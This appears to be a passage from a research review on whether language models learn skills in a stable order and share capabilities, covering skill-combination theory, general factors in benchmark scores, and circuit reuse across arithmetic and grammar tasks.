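Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, study combinations of skills and assume no order among them. Their example is a sentence about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of causes and some knowledge of demonstrations. In their theory, each piece of text requires k skills drawn at random from a very large pool. A model is competent at a skill if it can answer questions about most of the pieces that require it.

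They take scaling laws as given rather than trying to explain how training works. These laws are measured relationships between a model's error and the size of the model and its training data. According to one such law, making both ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable part of the error.

Suppose a model fails on 10% of the pieces of text. Because the skills are scattered at random over the pieces, the failures cannot concentrate on many of the skills, so the model must be reasonably competent at most of them. Suppose also that scaling the model up tenfold reduces its failure rate to 5%, and that the pieces are then joined in pairs. If a joined piece counts as a failure whenever the model fails on either half, the larger model still fails on at most 10% of the joined pieces. Each original piece requires k random skills, so each joined piece requires 2k, which can be treated as k random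 pairs. The original calculation then applies to pairs of skills, and a further tenfold increase extends it to groups of four.

In this theory, a hundredfold increase in scale takes a model from competence at most single skills to the same competence at most groups of four, without separate training on the combinations. With 10,000 skills, there are about 50 million pairs and 400 trillion groups of four, far too many for a training set to cover one by one.

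Much of this follows from the assumption of random mixing. If some combinations almost never occur in text, such as chess analysis in legal Finnish, a model can fail on all of them and its average error will hardly change. The guarantee applies only to text like the model's training text, and it does not predict how quickly a model will improve within one subject, such as mathematics. It also does not cover a skill that a model cannot begin to learn until it has learned another.

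### The order in which language models learn

Researchers looking for such prerequisites in large language models can rarely examine the models partway through training. Liu, Sun and colleagues used open models whose developers had published intermediate versions. They tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which is that models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, that this order is similar across models, and that the parts of a task are learned before the whole.

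They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital. They then chained simple operations into 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires forming "running" and then capitalising it. The main comparison covers ten models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. For each model, they took about 20 versions from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the whole of training if it ended sooner, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed 80%.

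The models learned the skills in similar orders. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders. Copying came first. Simple operations on letters, finding facts in a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to also came early, while multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning came late.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. All three of those cases involved the task of giving a first letter. That task may have been harder on its own than within the composite, because the paper's example of it asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite tasks take the first letter of a single word.

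The study also compared how the models represented each task internally, by averaging a model's internal activity over the prompts it answered correctly. The researchers then predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, using only the learning curves of other tasks and the similarity of their internal activity. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error grew on every model, by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Related composite tasks therefore develop in similar ways that their parts alone do not explain.

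### Frequency, difficulty or dependence?

Models can learn skills in a stable order even if the skills don't depend on each other. In the quantization and domino models, networks learn unrelated skills in a predictable order because some are more frequent. If most collections of text contain more copying than multi-step arithmetic, models trained on different collections will learn copying first. Liu, Sun and colleagues compared several models, including Amber and Crystal, whose training data centred on ordinary language and code respectively. Despite this difference, the orders in which the two models learned the tasks had a correlation of 0.87. This weakens frequency as a complete explanation, but the relative frequencies of these simple tasks could be similar in both collections. The tasks would also differ in difficulty whatever the data, which could lead to a similar order.

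The finding that parts come before wholes can also be explained without assuming that learning one skill helps a model learn another. Suppose a model forms "running" correctly 80% of the time and capitalises correctly 80% of the time, and its errors on the two are independent. It will do both correctly only 64% of the time, so each simple task has reached the threshold while the composite has not.

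The results also depend on the threshold used to decide when a model has learned a task. When Liu, Sun and colleagues used 80% of each model's own best score instead of a fixed 80% accuracy, the average correlation between models fell to 0.50, and the lowest for any pair was 0.08. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach most of its own best score while still performing badly. But some models never reach the fixed threshold on some tasks, and the study places all of those tasks together at the end of the order. Tasks that two models both fail to learn can therefore make their orders look more alike. An unlearned composite task also counts as emerging no earlier than its parts, and composite tasks that involved reversing a word usually stayed at zero accuracy throughout training.

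To separate dependence from these alternatives, researchers would have to change the training data and nothing else. They could remove most examples of a simple skill from the pretraining data, then check whether a composite skill that uses it takes longer to appear than an equally frequent and difficult skill that does not. Liu, Sun and colleagues could not do this because they worked with models that others had already trained.

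Minniti and colleagues varied the data, though only in small networks. In their theory, the time to learn a unit of computation is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network can already do, divided by the share of examples that require it. A network that can already square a number can compute its eighth power by squaring three times, which makes the eighth power easier to learn. But if examples of the eighth power are common enough and examples of squaring rare enough, the network may learn the eighth power first, without using squaring.

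They tested this with parity tasks arranged in two levels, where the definition of each "child" task included the answer to a "parent" task. They changed only how often each level appeared. When child tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as parent tasks, the network learned the child first in none of 96 cases. When child tasks were twice as frequent, it learned the child first in seven cases, and when they were five times as frequent, in 73. So a network can learn the parent first in every case even if it doesn't need the parent to learn the child.

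The same paper reports a less artificial test, in which a small transformer learned to write numbers as English words from 300 examples. Again, the units of computation it learned later tended to be the less frequent ones. In a separate experiment, Minniti and colleagues wrote a program for naming numbers and used its intermediate steps as extra training targets, which raised another transformer's accuracy from 84.9% to 94.7%. Training on a skill's intermediate steps can therefore improve learning, but here this took human work as well as computation. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on large language models or ordinary text.

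They also measured how much depth adds to learning time, using a hierarchy of 60 parity tasks with more levels. Frequency alone explained 91% of the variation in learning times. After they allowed for frequency, each additional level multiplied learning time by about 1.14. A task four levels up therefore took about 1.7 times as long as an equally frequent task at the bottom, whereas a task ten times rarer took nearly ten times as long.

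## Do capabilities rise together because they have a common cause?

Researchers can rarely retrain a large model with one skill left out of its training data, but they can compare the test scores of released models. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others that look unrelated. This pattern could come from a single ability behind all the tests, from training that improves many independent skills together, or from companies that work on many skills at once.

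### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose that five models take tests in maths, coding and French, with these invented results:

| Model | Maths | Coding | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| E | 90 | 50 | 80 |

The correlation between two tests measures how closely the models' scores on them rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship. A correlation matrix sets out the figures for every pair of tests:

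| | Maths | Coding | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coding | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| French | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. In 1904, Charles Spearman reported this pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed a single underlying quantity, *g* or general intelligence, to explain it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among the models. Analysts usually first rescale the tests so that each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which gives the three tests here a total variance of 3. The first component weights the tests nearly equally, so a model's score on it closely tracks its average result. It accounts for 2.73 of the total variance, or 91%. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, accounts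 for another 7%. It weights coding positively and French negatively, so models A and D, which are relatively better at coding, score higher on it than B and C, which are relatively better at French.

If every pair among k tests has correlation r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. For ten tests with correlations of 0.75, that is 77.5%. A large first component is therefore another way of expressing a high average correlation and adds no separate evidence of a common ability.

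Factor analysis models each score as a common factor multiplied by a "loading", plus a remainder specific to that test, which includes measurement error. If a maths test has a loading of 0.9 and a French test has one of 0.8, the predicted correlation between them is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance in maths and 0.8² = 64% of the variance in French. PCA has no such remainder. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that PCA in effect treats all the variation as shared. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

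A general factor summarises scores, whichever method produces it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes this statistical regularity from the claim that a single capacity causes it. A price index similarly summarises the prices of bread, rent and fuel. When the index rises, bread has probably become more expensive, but the index didn't cause the increase.

### How strong is the general factor?

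Burnell and colleagues (2023) did the first factor analysis of language models, and Ilić and Gignac (2024) followed with a much larger sample. Kearns describes both studies and adds his own analysis, and Krakauer contributes another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed widely used benchmarks, while *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) analysed only tests of creativity. Epoch AI applied PCA to the data behind its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model.

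| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 tasks | Factor analysis | 33%* |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | PCA | About half |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | Factor analysis | 72%* |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | PCA | 90% |
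| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 67 datasets in 6 groups | Factor analysis | 81.5% |

*Share of the variance that all the factors explain together, not of the total.

According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. Most of the figures for models are higher, but the samples and tests differ too much for a strict comparison.

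Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, so the factors were not independent. The three-factor model fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards of social science, which the researchers attributed to the small sample.

Ilić and Gignac looked for several abilities like those psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They started with 3,862 open models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They found one factor with a high loading on every test, 0.81 on average, and a smaller factor that covered reading, writing and specialised knowledge. No acceptable statistical model of the scores divided the tests as they had expected.

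Epoch AI has also published the correlations between individual benchmarks. The median was 0.73, using rank correlation, which compares only the order in which two tests place the models. The results summary gives a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The methods section swaps these two figures, but the summary's order fits Epoch AI's conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

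The correlations for individual pairs of tests are less certain. Some pairs had only five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated tests have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

### Claudiness, and two worlds that look alike

Epoch AI compared its components with those from random data of the same shape to judge which were worth interpreting. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

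The second component gives positive weight to "agentic" tests, in which a model works through many steps, for example to operate a computer or play the factory-building game *Factorio*. It gives negative weight to tests of visual understanding and to some of the hardest maths problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI's essay therefore calls the component "Claudiness".

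The essay treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, in which each ability needs its own work. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became very good at it without becoming exceptional at advanced maths. A company could not produce this profile in the strictest version of the deep world, where developers can raise only one underlying ability. But a milder version, with one strong general ability and some room for specialisation, is consistent with the same profile. Claudiness also combines several differences between the companies' models. If Anthropic put less work into video, for example, that would contribute to Claudiness but would not show whether practice at coding helps with maths.

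The first component can't settle the question either, because it would appear in both worlds. Suppose maths and coding need completely separate training, and three companies with budgets of 10, 20 and 30 units each divide their money equally between the two. Their models receive 5, 10 and 15 units of training in each. The company with the largest budget has the best model at both, even though no unit spent on maths improved coding. In the deep world, the companies would spend their whole budgets on one ability, and their models would finish in the same order on both tests.

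The algebra is also the same. Model i's result on test j depends on ability_i × loading_j in the deep world and on budget_i × share_j in the contingent world, where share_j is the part of its budget that every company devotes to test j. Both are one number for the model multiplied by one number for the test, so a single component reproduces the pattern. A fourth company that put 25 of its 30 units into coding would break the pattern and create a second component. The number of components therefore depends partly on how differently the companies spend their money, and even entirely separate abilities will look like one if the companies all want the same mix of skills.

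Even if the correlation between capabilities is contingent, it is useful to forecasters, because progress on one capability would still be a sign of progress on others.

Epoch AI considers companies' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence than Claudiness for the contingent world. A company has less reason to buy separate training material for each industry if improvement in one carries over to the rest. But the spending shows only what companies expect to be worthwhile, and training on one industry's tasks could still help with others. The history of AI has examples of both worlds. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else, whereas early language models trained on ordinary web text beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

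### Release dates, computing power and the choice of tests

Release date can make unrelated abilities correlate. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase as children grow. In a similar example from Epoch AI, one measure, the length of task that a model can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test.

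Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. For each of his five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to scores against release date, then analysed only how far each model stood above or below the line. The trend accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive. So release date inflates the general factor, but a model that does better than others from the same period on one benchmark also tends to do better on the rest.

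Scale may be one reason capabilities rise together, because companies release large and small models at the same time. Kearns studied this with 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and questions about lists of objects. He used each model's number of parameters to predict its score on each task, then correlated the parts of the scores that size didn't explain. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation may still partly reflect computing power, since two models of the same size can train on very different amounts of text.

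Computing power is a common cause of high scores on different tasks, but it can raise them without improving an ability the tasks share. If a model's knowledge consists of many independent skills, as in the quantization model, more training adds some skills that help with French and others that help with chess.

Krakauer points out that models also train on overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their capabilities correlate without a shared mechanism. A company with better text than its rivals may produce models that are better at history, grammar and programming, even though each skill depends on different pages.

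Leaderboards of open models have a related problem, because many entries are near-copies of others and have the same strengths and weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac discarded about 85% of their original sample to reduce this duplication. Kearns dropped only the models with incomplete results, so his 4,395 models probably provide far fewer than 4,395 independent comparisons.

Companies also know which benchmarks customers and competitors will look at. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a large table of results that, according to Epoch AI, showed the model as state of the art on 19 benchmarks. A company that wants good results throughout such a table has a reason to train for every benchmark in it. Scores can also rise because the training data contains test questions or close imitations of them. Krakauer adds that people design new benchmarks with existing models in mind and companies then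 optimise for those benchmarks, a feedback loop that human intelligence tests don't have.

Finally, the result depends on which tests and models a study includes. The ADeLe Team, which promotes an alternative based on 18 predefined abilities, notes that factor analysis can detect an ability only if models differ in it. If every model in a sample writes grammatical English, no grammar factor will appear, however much the other skills depend on grammar. The same happens with an ability that none of the models has. The team suggests that some studies find one factor and others find two or three mainly because the samples of models change and the sets of tests are narrow.

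Beaty and colleagues' creativity study used less familiar tests, covering humour, storytelling, figurative language, brainstorming, problem solving and scientific ideas, and still found a single dominant factor. This factor was related to general knowledge and reasoning but separable from them. On five tasks that both people and models attempted, creativity was more general in the models than in the people. These results make it harder to attribute the general factor entirely to companies training for popular maths and coding benchmarks.

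However, two features of the study could make its factor look stronger than it is. First, the study averaged scores across many datasets within each group, which cancels out differences specific to a single test. Second, it used AI judges to score 24 of the benchmarks. It corrected for each judge's strictness, but if the judges all prefer a certain style, a model that writes in that style will score higher in every group.

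Epoch AI suggested testing between the two worlds more directly by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure no developer has trained on it, and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what companies have trained their models on.

Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to this test by adapting three tasks that neuropsychologists use with people. The model has to complete a grid of patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens without opening the same box unnecessarily, and sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tasks had a correlation of 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. But the picture version of the pattern task had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks.

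The first result is consistent with a broad common ability, and the second suggests that some kinds of visual reasoning depend little on it. But the second result is a correlation of 0.09 across only ten models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The pictures also came from a public dataset, so some developers may already have trained their models on them.

### A general factor made of many small parts

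A general factor can also arise without a single underlying ability, when tests share many small processes. Godfrey Thomson proposed this explanation of human test scores in 1916, and it became known as the sampling theory.

Suppose a model can carry out 1,000 small processes, such as keeping track of a quantity or recognising a negation. Models differ in how well they perform each process, and skill at one is uncorrelated with skill at another. Each test draws on 750 of the processes at random, and a model's score is the sum of its performance on them. Any two tests will share about 562 processes, so the correlation between them will be about 562/750 = 0.75. By the formula given earlier, the first component of ten such tests would account for 77.5% of the variance, even though nothing in this example corresponds to general ability. Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar figure, 75%, for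 ten real benchmarks, although they used factor analysis.

The sampling theory lies between the deep and the contingent worlds. If each process takes one unit of training, learning the first capability takes 750 units. The second capability also needs 750 processes, but the model already has about 562 of them, so it takes only about 188 more units. The same correlation of 0.75 is therefore compatible with very different marginal costs:

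| Explanation of the correlation | Cost of the second capability alone | Cost once the model has the first |
|---|---|---|
| One ability governs both tests | 750 | Close to 0 |
| The tests share many small processes | 750 | About 188 |
| The abilities are separate, but companies train for both | 750 | 750 |

The numbers are invented, but the three rows could not be distinguished using test scores alone. Finding that a network has no "general ability" component wouldn't help either, because in the middle row a large saving is possible without one.

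### Separating scale from ability, and adding more dimensions

Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size. He compared factor analyses that omitted size with ones that let it influence the factors directly.

Kearns also transformed the scores to undo an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. A score on a multiple-choice test can't stay far below the level of guessing or go above 100%, so the same gain in ability may barely change a score near either end of the range but raise it sharply in the middle.

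With the original scores and no information about model size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained together, and the next accounted for 16%. When Kearns transformed the scores and added model size, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first had its highest loadings on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of several changes.

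Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory, but another of his analyses indicates that transforming the scores split the dominant factor, and that adding model size made little difference. When he transformed the scores without adding size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. These three factors are not evidence of separate abilities. They all rise with model size, and the method lets factors correlate with each other, so they could still have a common cause.

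Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original dominant factor. Separately, Kearns predicted the models' results on each task from a PCA of their results on the other 18. Without using size, this method predicted the highest-scoring models' results better than size alone did on all 19 tasks. Models of the same size evidently differ in something that affects many tasks, such as the quality of their training data. His own method, which combines factors with size, had a lower average error than PCA, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

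Describing ability with more than one dimension can show differences that are lost in a single score. Most people find the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark easy but can only guess at graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't represent this, because it would have to rank people both above and below those models.

In 2026, analysts added human results to Epoch AI's index and extended it from one axis to four, corresponding roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-axis version predicted missing scores better than the single index. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The runs produced consistent axes only after the analysts assumed that human experts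 are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. The second assumption makes scores on the axes rise together over time, so their joint rise can't count as evidence of a common cause.

### Has the general factor weakened?

If companies have begun to specialise, the general factor should shrink. Krakauer tested this by grouping models into four periods and running a separate PCA on each. He used four benchmarks: exam questions in many subjects, school arithmetic problems, competition maths and short programming tasks.

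| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the rise to companies scaling up similar models and the fall to diverging designs. The last period includes the first "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer. Such models might improve more in competition maths than in general knowledge.

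Four models are too few to support the last figure. Even if the four tests were unrelated, the first component in a sample of four models would explain about 60% of the variance on average, by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the standard significance test can't be applied to this period and calls the result descriptive. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is based on eight models for the first figure and seven for the second.

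The tests had also become easier for the models. As more models approach full marks, the differences between their scores shrink and depend more on flawed questions and luck. Correlations then fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. When Krakauer pooled models from all periods, the first component stayed above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% and ending at 93%. But these figures include the inflation from release dates that analyzing each period separately was meant to remove.

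Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the general factor (the first component) from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this to mean that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, for example code at the expense of knowledge. If he is right, the negative correlations would be evidence of interference.

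But removing the first component automatically produces negative correlations. The tests have nearly equal weights here, so removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests that vary equally, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. A model that improved at everything, but most at coding, would appear to have lost knowledge. To detect a real loss, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with and without the extra code and compare their scores on knowledge tests.

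## Which internal parts do different tasks share, and does it matter?

Researchers can look for shared processes by changing a model's internal activity during a task and seeing how its answers change. This is more direct than relying on test scores.

### How researchers find a circuit

The search for shared parts usually starts with two prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used sentences about pairs of people, such as Matthew and Robert having fun at school. If the text continues "Robert gave a ring to", the next word should be "Matthew", but if Matthew is the giver, it should be "Robert".

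The researchers run the model on both prompts and record every component's output. In a technique called activation patching, they then run the second prompt again, but replace one component's output with its output from the first prompt. If the model's answer shifts towards "Matthew", the component carries information that affects the choice. If nothing changes, the component may be irrelevant, or another component may be compensating for it. After testing every component, the researchers rank them by effect and keep those above a cut-off as the circuit.

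A component can affect the answer directly or by changing what later components do. Path patching separates these two effects. The researchers patch one component but hold the later ones at their original outputs, except those whose response they want to measure. They first find the components that act directly on the answer, then those that feed them, and so on back towards the start of the network.

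Patching components one at a time is slow in a large model, so many recent studies use attribution patching. This much faster but approximate method uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once.

Researchers can also ablate a component, or switch it off, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. To test a whole circuit, they leave it alone and replace all activity outside it with activity from the altered prompt. The circuit's "faithfulness" is the share of the model's performance that remains. Suppose the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's is 4 on the original prompt and −1 on the altered one. If the difference is 3 when only the circuit is left alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

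The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap. It is the number of parts that both circuits contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains. If two circuits have ten parts each and share six, they contain 14 different parts in total, so the index is 6/14, or about 0.43. An index of 1 means the circuits are identical.

Large circuits overlap by chance, so the index needs a baseline. Two random halves of a network have an index of about 0.33, while two random samples of 1% have an index of about 0.005.

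### Names and colours in GPT-2

Merullo and colleagues provided the first strong evidence that most of a circuit can serve two tasks that look unrelated. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. One task used the sentence about Matthew and Robert. In the other, the model was given a list of three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and had to name the colour of one of them.

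In the name task, some attention heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. "Inhibition" heads then reduce the attention that later "mover" heads give to Robert, so the mover heads copy the other name, Matthew. In the colour task, heads detect that "pencil" is repeated. "Content gatherer" heads then pass on which object the question is about, and mover heads copy its colour. Both tasks therefore involve detecting a repetition and copying a word, but the middle step steers the mover heads away from a wrong answer in the name task and towards the right answer in the colour task.

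The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads in total and shared 25 of them (78%). GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of similar size would share about two. The method does not find the same heads for every task. In the smaller GPT-2 Small, the circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater shared essentially no heads with the name circuit. However, Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap.

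They then tried to repair the model's weak performance on colours. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the list, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they did not target the wrong colours more than the right one. They forced the three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the fourth head raised it to 78.1%.

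The researchers had to know which colours were wrong before they could direct the heads to them, so this repair supplied most of the answer and doesn't show that the model was close to solving the task by itself. But the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours after the change, which shows that they respond to inhibition in the same way in both tasks.

GPT-2 Medium had attention heads that could have helped with the colour task, but it failed to use them properly. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question concerns isn't ready when the inhibition heads act, since a transformer computes its layers in a fixed order. If so, a mechanism learned for one task may be of little use for another until further training makes the right information available by the layer where the mechanism acts.

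### The same sum in symbols, code and stories

Arithmetic allows a more controlled comparison, because researchers can pose the same sum in several forms. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three of Meta's open Llama models on sums written as symbols, Python code and short word problems. For each form, the researchers took problems the model answered correctly and ranked the neurons in the later MLP blocks by their effect on the answer.

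Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three forms. The overlap peaked when the researchers kept the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and fell as they added less important ones. They then tested the shared neurons by replacing the activity of all the others in the later layers with its average. When they drew the shared set from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the model added and subtracted almost as well as it did intact. Removing the shared neurons severely impaired performance, whereas removing an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

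Although the forms share these neurons, Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of the multiplication problems written as Python, 75.4% of those written as symbols and 65.3% of the word problems. The researchers took problems that the model solved as code or as word problems but got wrong as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

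Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit. But the successful and failed runs involved the same sum, and the copied activity included layers from which a simple classifier could already decode the answer. Copying that activity may have supplied a finished answer instead of repairing a calculation. If so, the three forms share a way of producing the answer, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the calculation they share.

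The researchers also classified the shared neurons' roles by the patterns they respond to, such as numbers in a certain range or results with a certain remainder. On average, only 30.6% had exactly the same roles in all three forms. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75 between a neuron's roles in two forms.

### Sums in digits and sums in words

A person who can work out 2 + 5 can also work out "two plus five". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for language models, and whether a model's success with number words depends on the circuit it uses for digits.

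They tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 arithmetic problems. Each problem added or subtracted two or three numbers of two or three digits. They gave each model every problem in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, for example "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Each prompt included one worked example.

To find a circuit, the researchers paired each problem with a version that swapped plus and minus signs, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They estimated how much each neuron in the MLP blocks contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the first problem over its answer to the second, and kept the top 1%. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because in a form where the model usually fails, a search based on the correct answers would find neurons that could have produced those answers instead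 of the neurons the model used.

| Form of the sum | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit (Jaccard) | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An index of 0.145 means the digit and English circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, compared with about 1% for random circuits of this size. In every model, the English circuit overlapped most with the digit circuit and the Italian circuit overlapped least. The average accuracies follow the same order. But models generally train on far more English than Italian, which could raise both overlap and accuracy without one causing the other.

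The comparison between models has a similar weakness. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were better at English sums, with a correlation of 0.75. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, and several of the models are closely related. Better training data might also increase both overlap and accuracy.

De Varda and colleagues therefore compared individual sums within each model, which removes differences between models. For each sum, they measured "loading", the total contribution of the digit circuit's neurons to the model's preference between the two answers. Higher loading correlated with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation was 0.38 in English and about 0.3 in the other two languages. Because attribution patching is approximate, they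 also patched the digit circuit directly. Its effect again predicted which sums the model solved.

Low use of the digit circuit predicts failure better than high use predicts success. Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low, while at high loading the model was more likely to be right, but not certain to be. This is what one would expect if the circuit were necessary but not sufficient for a sum in words, since the model must also read the number words and write the answer in words.

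The failures at low loading also count against the idea that these models learned a separate way to add in each language. A model with a separate method for Italian sums should solve some of them without using its digit circuit, and this almost never happened. But the digit circuit has no special status, because when the researchers balanced the sums for accuracy, a circuit found in any of the four forms could predict success in the others. Circuits found using digit sums that the model got wrong did not predict success in other forms.

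In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness better than loading did. In English, uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variance in correctness and loading for 11.0%. The figures were 20.4% and 5.3% in Spanish, and 11.1% and 6.0% in Italian. Loading did at least as well as two classifiers that the researchers had trained on the model's internal activity, and it needed no correct answers to learn from.

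De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why overlap and success go together. They also point out that they identified sets of neurons, not the procedure those neurons carry out.

The models reuse neurons for the same arithmetic in different forms, and success seems to depend on this reuse, which suggests that learning one form may reduce the effort needed to learn another. Yet the typical model solves most sums written in digits and fails almost two-thirds of the same sums written in English, so a circuit that works for one form evidently isn't enough for a model to handle another.

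### Arithmetic and grammar

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared less similar tasks. The circuits they identified consisted of connections between components rather than the components themselves. They studied five models on ten tasks, including arithmetic in digits and in words, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

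They measured how much the circuits for different tasks overlapped. They also ran a swap test, in which they kept only the circuit for one task and checked how well the model could do another. Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in English words had relatively similar circuits, and each circuit worked fairly well for the other task. The circuit for one grammar task also tended to work for other grammar tasks. Arithmetic and grammar circuits overlapped little and did not work well for each other's tasks.

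Two further comparisons helped explain this pattern. In the first, the models had to write out an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 in words without calculating it. The circuit for this task differed from the one for calculating the same expression, so the circuits depend on the task as well as the input.

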